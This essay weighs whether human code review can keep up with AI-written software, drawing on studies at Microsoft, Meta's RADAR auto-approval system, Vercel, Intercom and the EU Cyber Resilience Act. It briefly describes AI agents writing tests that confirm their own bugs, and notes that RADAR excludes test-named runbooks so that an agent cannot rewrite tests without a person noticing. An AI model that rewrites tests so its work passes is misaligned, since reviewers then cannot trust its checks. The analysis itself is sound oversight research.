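# Can human review keep up with AI-written software, and do AI-driven attacks call for AI-assisted defence?

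## How software is checked before release and repaired afterwards

In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves a change to a program before it becomes part of that program. Software companies and open-source projects (those whose code anyone may read and reuse) combine review with tests and other checks, which together are called verification. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all the code and other people reviewed it. AI systems now write much of it, and both attackers and defenders use them to search finished software for flaws. People disagree about how much of the checking humans can or should still do, and about what defenders need to do in response to attackers' use of AI. Both disputes depend on the details of how a change reaches users and how developers repair a flaw after release.

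### From a proposed change to a release

Suppose a photo-sharing company maintains an open-source library, a reusable piece of code, for reading image files. The company uses it in its own service, and other firms have built it into their products. One of the company's developers wants to add support for a new image format. She writes the code in a separate copy and then submits a pull request (Meta's engineers call it a diff), a proposed change that stays apart from the main codebase until someone approves it. The pull request shows every line she added or removed, along with her description of what she changed and why.

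Automated checks usually come first. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers; here they open a few dozen sample pictures and check that each is displayed correctly. Automated analysis examines the code without running it and flags known patterns of error, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. Both are easy to repeat, but they catch only what somebody thought to look for. Formal verification is stricter. It uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do, though the proof covers only what the specification contains. Such proofs have been laborious to prepare, and most commercial software has gone without them.

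Then a person reads the change. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes this step at Microsoft, where more than 40,000 developers had used a reviewing tool called CodeFlow. The developer who wrote the change chose reviewers and sent them a message. The reviewers opened the changed files and commented on particular lines, and some comments grew into long discussions. The reviewers then signed off or waited for the developer to fix something. Today an AI reviewer, a system that comments on pull requests and may approve or reject them, often takes part too.

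Human reviews vary widely in how much evidence they leave. In a substantive review, the reviewer writes at least one comment. A silent approval has no comments, so the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully or didn't read it at all.

Once the reviewers approve, the developer merges the change into the main codebase. The company might release the new version to one user in a hundred, watch for crashes and complaints, and extend it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the developers revert the change by merging another that undoes it. Reverts are easy to count, so researchers often use them as a rough sign of faults. However, teams sometimes revert sound code because plans have changed, and a fault that nobody notices causes no revert.

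### From a flaw to an installed patch

Suppose the new image code has such a fault. Every file in the format begins with the picture's width and height. The code sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size, then copies in whatever data follows. If there is more data than that size requires, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. The tests and monitoring missed this because neither the sample pictures nor ordinary photographs contain surplus data. But someone who carefully builds a file that does may be able to run commands on any machine that opens it. A flaw that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability, and a working way to use it is called an exploit.

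Months later a security researcher discovers the flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by feeding the library millions of malformed files until one crashes it. AI systems now do this work too. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that Google was giving the model to trusted defenders first. The flaw has been in users' copies of the software since the release, so an attacker may already have found it.

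A crash may point to a vulnerability, but many crashes are harmless. To confirm a vulnerability, the researcher builds a file that triggers it every time and works out what an attacker would gain. This demonstration is nearly an exploit, so a leak at this point would do real damage.

The usual next step is coordinated disclosure. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the library's maintainer, who decides what the project merges, and publishes only after allowing time for a fix, commonly ninety days. Until then, secrecy is the main protection, and it works badly if other people are likely to find the same flaw on their own.

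The maintainer has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. In this example, a few lines of code would be enough to compare the declared size with the actual amount of data and reject the file if they differ. The patch is also a pull request, so it needs the same tests and review as any other, usually in less time. It can still be wrong, for example by blocking one way to trigger the memory error but missing another.

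The maintainer publishes a description of the flaw along with the fixed version, and the flaw receives an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This can be the most dangerous moment for anyone who is slow to update, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see where the weakness was. A patch protects a system only once someone has installed it, and some devices never get the update. The photo company can update its own servers the same afternoon, but the firms that built the library into their products have to notice the announcement, rebuild and test their software, and ship new releases, which their customers then have to install.

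### What review was for

A human reviewer approved the image code and missed the flaw. Research from before AI tools became widespread suggests that such misses were not unusual.

Formal code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan described a procedure in which a group checked code line by line in long meetings. The lighter review that replaced it used a tool instead of a meeting but kept the same official purpose. To test how far practice matched that purpose, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was a top reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, and making code cleaner and more consistent was one for 39%. But 29% of the comments concerned improvements of that sort and 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Five comments were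 about security. One senior developer recalled reviews in which a colleague had commented on the formatting but missed a security problem.

Much of the value of code review came from other benefits. All but one of the interviewees mentioned learning, and authors and reviewers learned from each other. Some authors copied in a whole mailing list to tell the team what was about to change. Managers wanted a second person to understand each part of the system in case the first one left. Reviewers also sometimes proposed a better design than the author's.

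Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change they were reviewing. Of the programmers in the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and most said that people who knew the files gave different, usually deeper, feedback. Reviewers also could not count on getting a detailed description of the code. The developer-productivity firm DX cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote one.

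*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions, also from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily later developers can work on the code. Familiarity mattered here too, as the developers who wrote the code found a third of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of it, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third visit. Comments were also less useful when a review covered 20 or more files.

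The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Both studies describe a single company, and both counted comments but not the faults that got through, so they can't show what proportion of faults reviewers caught. One comment that prevents a serious failure may matter as much as a hundred about variable names. Still, the studies make it hard to see review as only a way to catch bugs, and any proposal to replace human reviewers also has to account for the teaching and shared knowledge that review provides.

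### Why reading kept pace with writing

Review took a lot of time even then. Czerwonka and colleagues cite a survey that put it at six hours a week per developer, and the median change took about 24 hours to collect all its approvals. Yet the work stayed manageable without anyone planning for it. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) says this was because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. This is a practitioner's account, not a measurement, but the Microsoft figures fit it reasonably well, since six hours of reviewing left most of the week for other work.

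In a hypothetical case where a change takes ten hours to write and one hour to review, ten developers writing full time create about enough review work for one more person. Hiring doesn't alter that ratio, because each new developer both writes and reviews code. If writing time falls to one hour and review time stays the same, the same ten developers create enough review work for ten more people.

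### What coding agents changed, and how much they write

Early AI tools upset this balance less than later ones did. Autocomplete proposed the next few lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected them immediately. Chatbots followed, and people used them to generate short snippets, which they copied into their editors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates this chatbot stage to 2023–2025 in the company's own work. With both tools, someone had at least glanced at each piece of code before it reached a pull request.

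A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps. It can search the codebase, edit several files, run the tests, fix what failed and submit the whole pull request. Anthropic describes agents that now delegate hours of work to other agents. The person who set the task may never have read the result, so the reviewer may be the first human to read it. The result can also be very large. A team at Google Cloud describes a pull request that no single reviewer could grasp. The developers tried to split it up but could not untangle the chain of dependencies between its parts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that a bottleneck in review held back the gains from agents.

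Nobody has a good measurement of AI's share of all new code. The most familiar figure comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the earlier figures as 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

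*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures from a mid-sized software company that gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as created by AI rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026, and the load on each reviewer doubled.

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Google's is a share of code, the 90% is a share of whole pull requests under a label that the researchers did not control, and Sonar's is based on respondents' estimates. The total amount of code matters to reviewers at least as much as the share, and it may have changed even more. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

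People can still be involved in the work when AI writes a high share of the code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved. This does not establish who verifies the changes, because someone can steer an agent closely without reading the code it writes.

### Two questions and one queue

Can human review keep up with the rate at which AI writes code, and if not, what should check the code instead? If attackers use AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, do defenders have to use AI too?

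The engineering question and the security question are hard to separate fully, as the image library shows. An attacker could find the vulnerability because a reviewer had missed it. If defenders use an AI system to search the library for flaws, it will produce bug reports, some of them mistaken, and patches, each of which is another pull request. Someone or something has to check whether the reports are real and the patches correct. If that check is already the slow step, finding flaws faster may mostly lengthen the maintainer's queue.

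## The case that people must go on reviewing what models write

Some well-known programmers who build software with AI still insist that a person check the code before it ships. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects their statements. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, writes "I still review every line". Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, asks his readers, "Please don't ever ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review." Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django framework, calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. Ordinary developers seem to agree. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and they expected review to remain essential over the next five years and to take at least as much effort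 as it does now.

People can hold this view and still think the tools are good. Osmani, for one, calls coding agents extraordinarily good. Supporters of human review give four main reasons for keeping it, and some of those reasons justify reading much less code than others do.

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Suppose the photo-sharing company asks a coding agent to delete any photo that has spent 30 days in a user's bin. The agent writes a program that checks the photos in the bin every night. Each photo's record contains the date the user uploaded it and the date she put it in the bin. The agent mistakenly uses the upload date, so the program deletes any binned photo that the user uploaded at least 30 days ago.

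The agent then writes two tests, with the same misunderstanding.

| | Days since upload | Days in bin | What the code does | What the test expects | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40 | 0 | Deletes | Delete | Keep |
| Second test | 5 | 0 | Keeps | Keep | Keep |

Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the program. But a user who bins a two-year-old photo by accident will lose it that night. The first test also makes the bug harder to fix, because it will fail as soon as someone corrects the code.

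*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports a similar case in Java code. The code compared two pieces of text and gave the wrong answer because they were stored as different types of object. A model that saw the faulty code wrote a test requiring that wrong answer.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard exercises, leaving out the most obvious faults, and asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session, from the task description alone, caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step about code they could see did not close the gap. These were small models, such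 as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the percentages may not hold for the stronger ones that companies now use. However, more reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the fault (3.84%) than tests that exposed it (2.98%), and reasoning models tended to write more of the confirming tests.

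This is good evidence for an independent check. A human reviewer can provide one, but so can a fresh session, which is much cheaper. Osmani worries that models from the same family will still be "confidently agreeing in the same places", so he recommends two AI reviewers of different kinds. In a trial he describes, four such tools flagged 617 different places between them, and 93.4% of those were flagged by just one of the four. The tools clearly detect different things, but the trial can't measure how many faults all four missed.

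### When the request was incomplete

Even a fully independent tester can't check for a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose the police have asked the photo company to preserve one user's pictures. The company's lawyers know this, but it isn't in the request to the agent. Code that follows the request perfectly will destroy evidence, and tests based on the request will pass.

Osmani calls unspecified behaviour a "human-shaped gap" and doesn't expect it to close soon, because a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely flags a missing requirement. A human author would know why she wrote each part, but an agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has produced the change, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose from the code.

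I find this argument persuasive about human judgement and weaker about reading code.

A reviewer can only catch the problem if she knows about the police request, and she can't learn about it from the deletion code. A lawyer reading a one-paragraph plan would be more likely to catch it. Osmani himself describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans first, so a person has thought about the purpose of each change before any code exists. But agents make choices that aren't in the plan, and someone has to look at the code or the running program to find those.

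### Losing track of one's own code

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students who were adding features to a product very quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated parts of it. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. The loss matters most when something goes wrong. If a researcher reports the memory flaw in the image library, the maintainer needs to know which other parts of the code trust a file's declared size.

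*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this loss in a small experiment. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java program unaided and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted four faults in each program, and five in a third program that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had written with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that each fault took 32.5 seconds to find in the unaided code, 41.6 seconds in the AI-assisted code and 87.2 seconds in the unfamiliar code.

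These results give some support to the case for less human reading. The chatbot cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 and added only half a minute to the later search for faults. But each task involved a single method (a short, self-contained piece of code), and participants searched for faults in the same session, when their memories were fresh. A chatbot also leaves more of the work to the user than an agent does. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. A developer who never opens the agent's code is probably closer to the person looking at an unfamiliar program.

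Review is a natural way to prevent this, but Storey also recommends pair programming and walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write, and points out that no one person ever had to understand a whole system. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) likewise want to keep the knowledge needed for future maintenance and share it among several people, without aiming to understand every line. To gain that knowledge, a reviewer has to ask about the author's reasoning and assumptions, because she learns little by checking only that the code works.

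Greiler points out in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* that review spreads knowledge as a by-product. A team that reads less code will have to set aside time for that learning.

### Who answers for the result

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) repeats an old line from IBM training: "A computer can never be held accountable." Many open-source projects have turned this principle into a rule. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that 88 of 118 projects' AI policies require human oversight of contributions. The Selenium project, which makes a tool for testing websites, tells contributors they "must read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output" before asking anyone else to review it.

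But a person can be accountable for code they haven't read, and can approve code without reading it carefully. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a model that accidentally writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. The developer skims the change and approves it without noticing the error, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo argues that we also need to examine the release process and the organisation that runs the service. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a developer trusts a misleading AI security report, but still reserves the final decision to merge for people.

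The law mostly puts responsibility on the company. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products on the EU market. A firm that sells a product containing the image library has duties under the Act, while a volunteer who contributes code to someone else's open-source project does not. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also send a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act's main compliance deadline is in December 2027.

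The Act's annex, reproduced in *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. That clause doesn't mention human reviewers, and the Act describes its requirements as technology-neutral. The reporting deadlines may still give companies a reason to keep people who understand the code. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State, quoted in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026), says the challenge for many companies is working out within hours whether their products contain a vulnerability.

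Audit rules come a little closer to requiring a person to read the code. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, requires a review of custom software before release but allows that review to be automated. If a company does it by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. The standard also requires an authorised party to approve changes to live systems. SOC 2, a common audit for online services, examines whether a company tests and approves its changes. If the company's policy is that a colleague reads each change, the auditor checks whether that happened. Under these rules, companies are expected to approve changes, but they can often decide whether approval involves reading the code.

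Some guidelines are stricter and require human review of every pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites those of the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project.

### What reviewers say has changed

*Level Up!* mainly studied how AI-written code had changed reviewers' work. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them heavy reviewers, at a large multinational software company. In July and August 2026 they surveyed a random sample of the company's developers and analysed 2,590 responses, though only about 240 to 320 people answered most of the questions comparing the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

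Of those who answered, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees partly credited AI, which can fix small errors before a person looks. But 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 44% said code authors discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Some design decisions that people used to settle before writing the code now seem to reach the reviewer with it.

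The survey also asked how often particular problems came up compared with before.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than she wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The code was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 40% | 26% |
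| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

One interviewee remembered an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the mail view that people used nearly all the time. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix. Descriptions of code changes have improved, according to the survey, but interviewees complained that AI-written ones often left out why the author had made the change.

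Most reviewers (62%) said they had difficulty keeping up with the volume, while 18% disagreed, and 56% said keeping up had become harder since authors started using AI. AI reviewers had not obviously solved this. Among all respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and of those asked, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. But none of the study's measures of AI review use was correlated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty.

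Newman and colleagues suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, which would explain the correlation even if AI makes nothing worse. Those reviewers might be even further behind without AI. But the result makes it hard to believe that a company can fix the problem just by adding an AI reviewer.

Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen. Apart from AI tools, the most popular was an expectation that authors review their own changes before submitting them (27%), followed by more context about the author's intent (26%), better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%) and encouragement from management to do reviews (16%). The highest-ranked way of using AI was to have authors run an AI review before asking a person for one, ahead of using several AI reviewers or passes on one change.

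These are opinions from one company, and the response rate was 9%. People who found reviewing a burden may have been more likely to reply. The study did not test whether the remedies respondents favoured reduce faults or save time.

### Whether people can supply the review

Even if all four arguments are right, reviewers may not have enough hours for the reading they call for. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), from the software-tools company JetBrains, argues that because a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, the rational response is to read them all, but that this "scales terribly". After design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, JetBrains' researchers proposed tools that show reviewers which parts of a change are risky.

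Supporters of human review recognise the problem. Greiler, in *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, denies that human review is obsolete but says that AI is forcing teams to rethink how they do it.

Requiring human approval anyway could do harm. A reviewer with ten minutes for a thousand lines will probably approve them without comment, and the record will then make it look as if someone checked the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

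Many changes also don't need a careful reader. Correcting a spelling on a help page is much less risky than changing the payment system, and Meta already lets software approve some low-risk changes. Osmani accepts that humans will no longer read every line. He would give a change to a settings file an automated check and a glance, but put a payments change through several layers of checking, including review by a person who owns that system.

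One response to the shortage of review time is to make changes smaller. Osmani cites the maintainers of the programming language OCaml, who rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request that nobody had the capacity to review. Splitting such a change into fifty pull requests would make each one easier to understand, but reviewers would still have to read all 13,000 lines.

Another is to ask more of authors. Osmani wants them to state each pull request's purpose, its risk and AI's part in it, include proof that it works, and say where they most want a human opinion. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) tells the model to try again whenever its fix is hard to understand, until the change is "obviously correct", since generating another version takes so little effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly argues that contributions should arrive with evidence that someone understands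 them, has validated them and takes responsibility for them. But an agent can write a convincing explanation as easily as it writes code, and the photo-deletion example shows how little passing tests can prove. Asking the author a few questions may be a better test of whether she understands the change.

Projects can also limit what they accept. The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, don't allow contributions from autonomous agents. An open-source maintainer can easily refuse a stranger's pull request, but a reviewer in a company would hold up a colleague, who may have targets to meet. One interviewee in *Level Up!* mentioned an expectation of merging three pull requests a week.

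Requiring authors to understand their own changes also limits speed, because a team can then ship code only as fast as its authors can read it. Supporters of human review would accept that loss of speed, but it looks like a bad trade to someone who thinks most of the delayed changes were harmless.

As a compromise, Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones they label safe, reads the dangerous ones carefully and makes every merge decision himself. This keeps his queue manageable, but a dangerous change that the AI mislabels as safe may get only a few minutes of human attention.

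## The case for letting machines approve low-risk changes

Osmani still spends a few minutes on each pull request that an AI system has labelled safe. Others would drop even that check, arguing that reviewers have limited attention and that a company wastes it by requiring them to approve changes that rarely cause trouble. Under risk-based routing, software sorts changes by how much harm they might do, approves the safest itself and sends the rest to people.

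Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* makes this argument from the company's own records. Vercel, which hosts websites, had required a human to approve every pull request in one of its largest codebases. More than half of the approvals came without comment, and 18% came in under five minutes, yet the average change waited 29 hours to merge. Vercel argues that people should agree on what to build, but that most changes to a mature codebase only need a check that they work, which it says AI can do well.

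Letting machines approve low-risk changes is a fairly common idea. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a study of proposals for changing how developers collaborate, found risk-based review in 14 documents and a proposal to abolish human review in only one. The best-documented working example is Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Meta built it because coding agents were adding changes faster than people could review them.

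### What happens to a change in RADAR

Suppose an AI agent at Meta deletes a function that no other code seems to use. RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change. It sends people's changes down one route and automated changes down others, depending on their source. One source is the codemod, a program that makes the same kind of edit throughout a codebase. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers approve it once and RADAR accepts what it produces. If it uses a language model, its output can vary, so RADAR checks each change separately. The deletion comes from another source, RACER, an AI agent that does routine maintenance by following runbooks. Each runbook contains prepared instructions for one type of task, in this case removing unused code.

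To be eligible, a runbook needs a good record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents (serious failures in the live service), few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and enough merged changes to judge it by. This test applies only to runbooks; engineers vet codemods before RADAR accepts changes from them. RADAR also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It excludes any with a word such as "test" in the name, so that an agent can't rewrite the tests without a person noticing. A human author must have a suitable job or a recent history of contributions, and must be attached to an on-call rota, the group of engineers who respond when something breaks.

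Fixed checks then stop RADAR from approving changes to open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or anything that already requires an extra review. The checks also screen people's changes for forbidden phrases and file types.

A change that gets this far receives a Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely it is to cause a production incident. Meta sets the limits as percentiles. At P20, for example, a change passes only if its score is among the lowest 20%. These are the usual limits:

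| Source of the change | 60-day record required | Risk scores that pass | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No | No limit | No |
| Codemod that uses AI | No | Lowest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Lowest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | Yes | Lowest 50% | Yes |
| Person | No | Lowest 5% | Yes |

Changes made by a person therefore face a stricter limit than those made by a proven runbook. The limits are also relative, so P20 passes the safest fifth of changes, however risky they are. Organisations within Meta can choose their own limits, and one has effectively stopped applying the score to automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

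That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Deleting unused code, reformatting and adding tests count as safe. Logic errors, security vulnerabilities and large structural changes count as risks. The reviewer can approve a change only if every part of the change belongs to a safe category and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer is right when its confidence is 8.

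Finally, the change has to pass automated checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as tests. RADAR then merges the deletion after a set time unless a person rejects it first. A human author whose change passes can instead merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR cancels even that later review if the change meets stricter criteria. The author can always ask for an ordinary review instead.

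### Where the risk score came from

Meta first developed the score for code freezes, periods such as the Christmas shopping season when a company holds back changes to avoid outages. Experts used to list the risky parts of the codebase and freeze those, so even a correction to a comment in a listed file had to wait. Scoring each change let Meta hold back fewer changes. Meta (2025) reports 19 uses of its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run.

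Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, explain how they built their risk score. They collected 855,282 past changes from one part of Meta, of which 1,981 had caused serious incidents. Meta investigates every such incident, so they knew which change was to blame. They trained a language model to read each change's title, test plan and code, and to answer 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. The score is the probability the model assigns to answering 1.

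They then tested the model on 181,052 later changes. The 10% it scored as riskiest included 42.3% of the changes that caused incidents, and the riskiest half included 88.5%. For an older statistical model, which used facts such as the size of a change and its author's experience, the figures were 27.9% and 84.6%.

The older model had already done well in a real freeze. Mockus and Abreu (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, report that Meta held back only 16% of changes in the winter of 2023. It merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze and had 52% fewer outages, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. The two winters may have differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that the score can identify risky changes. It is weaker evidence for RADAR, because people still reviewed the changes Meta let through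 the freeze.

### The results at Meta

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production-incident rate.

Both rates are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not land. If every revert and incident came from a change that RADAR landed, and the rates for other changes already count only merged ones, the fairer ratios would still show large differences, at a little over one half for reverts and about one thirty-first for incidents.

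Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety. But they don't give the approval rate at the earlier limit, and their safety figures combine both periods, so readers can't check whether automation increased or whether safety declined.

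The speed results are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets this as 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% less time. The median time that changes spent awaiting or under review fell by 35%.

The researchers estimated these effects with a design in the style of difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. If automated changes took ten hours less after RADAR arrived, and other changes took two hours less over the same period, the estimated saving from RADAR would be eight hours. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the paper does not give the full model or test that assumption. Still, it would be surprising if removing the wait for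 a colleague's review saved no time.

### Would the changes have been safe anyway?

Adams and colleagues say the score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta merges 10,000 changes, 20 of them cause incidents, and human reviewers treat all 10,000 the same way.

| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 6 times |
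| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.44 times |
| All changes | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 1 |

The flagged changes caused incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others, even though both groups went through the same review. Low-risk changes would look safer whoever reviewed them, because they were selected for their low risk scores.

The loosest of the usual limits passes the safest half of changes. In Abreu and colleagues' test, that half contained 11.5% of the changes that caused incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's, still well above one fiftieth. But RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours jobs that rarely break anything, such as deleting unused functions. Those filters might explain the remaining gap, or the AI reviewer might catch faults that people miss. We can't separate these effects using the published ratios, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge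 that their estimate is not causal.

The score's training data adds to the uncertainty because it came from a period when people reviewed Meta's changes. Some kinds of change may have low scores partly because reviewers usually caught the mistakes in them, and those changes would become riskier without human review.

A footnote in the paper offers more direct evidence. Meta's experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is ambiguous. They probably had few incidents to examine. If other changes caused incidents at the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' test data, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents in 535,290 changes. The footnote is mildly reassuring, but the experts made their judgements after the fact, and the paper does not describe how.

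A randomised trial could settle the matter. Meta would send a random half of the changes RADAR had approved to a human reviewer before merging. Both halves would have the same mix of risks, so a difference in later incidents would show what human review contributed.

The trial would have to be very large. If about 18 in 535,290 changes cause an incident, each half of the trial would need roughly 700,000 changes to give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. RADAR handles enough changes to reach that number in a few months, but people would have to review 700,000 changes that Meta thinks don't need human review. Reverts are probably much more common than incidents, so a trial that counted reverts could be smaller.

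Meta does run randomised trials of code review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes and assigned an extra reviewer to a random half. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on that half, authors abandoned 13% more of the changes, and more of the final versions had acceptable risk scores. The trial did not measure incidents, so it doesn't show how many the extra reviewers prevented. It also covered the riskiest 5% of changes, while RADAR approves low-risk ones.

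### Evidence from smaller companies

The right comparison is between low-risk changes merged with and without human review, and Vercel comes closest to making it. The company had an AI model label each pull request as high or low risk, and let low-risk ones merge without review. None of the 671 that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people did review.

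This is much better than comparing low-risk changes with everything else, but Vercel does not describe assigning pull requests at random. Engineers could still ask for a review, and may have done so when they were unsure about a change. The sample is also small enough that, even with no reverts in 671 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% for the reviewed group. Vercel's result makes a large increase in reverts unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

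Other companies' figures have the same selection problem as Meta's. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that the company reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. Engineers may give agents the easier tasks, which would produce a gap even if agents and people wrote equally good code. Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused past outages. That would be true of any company that required human approval for every change, however many other faults its reviewers had caught.

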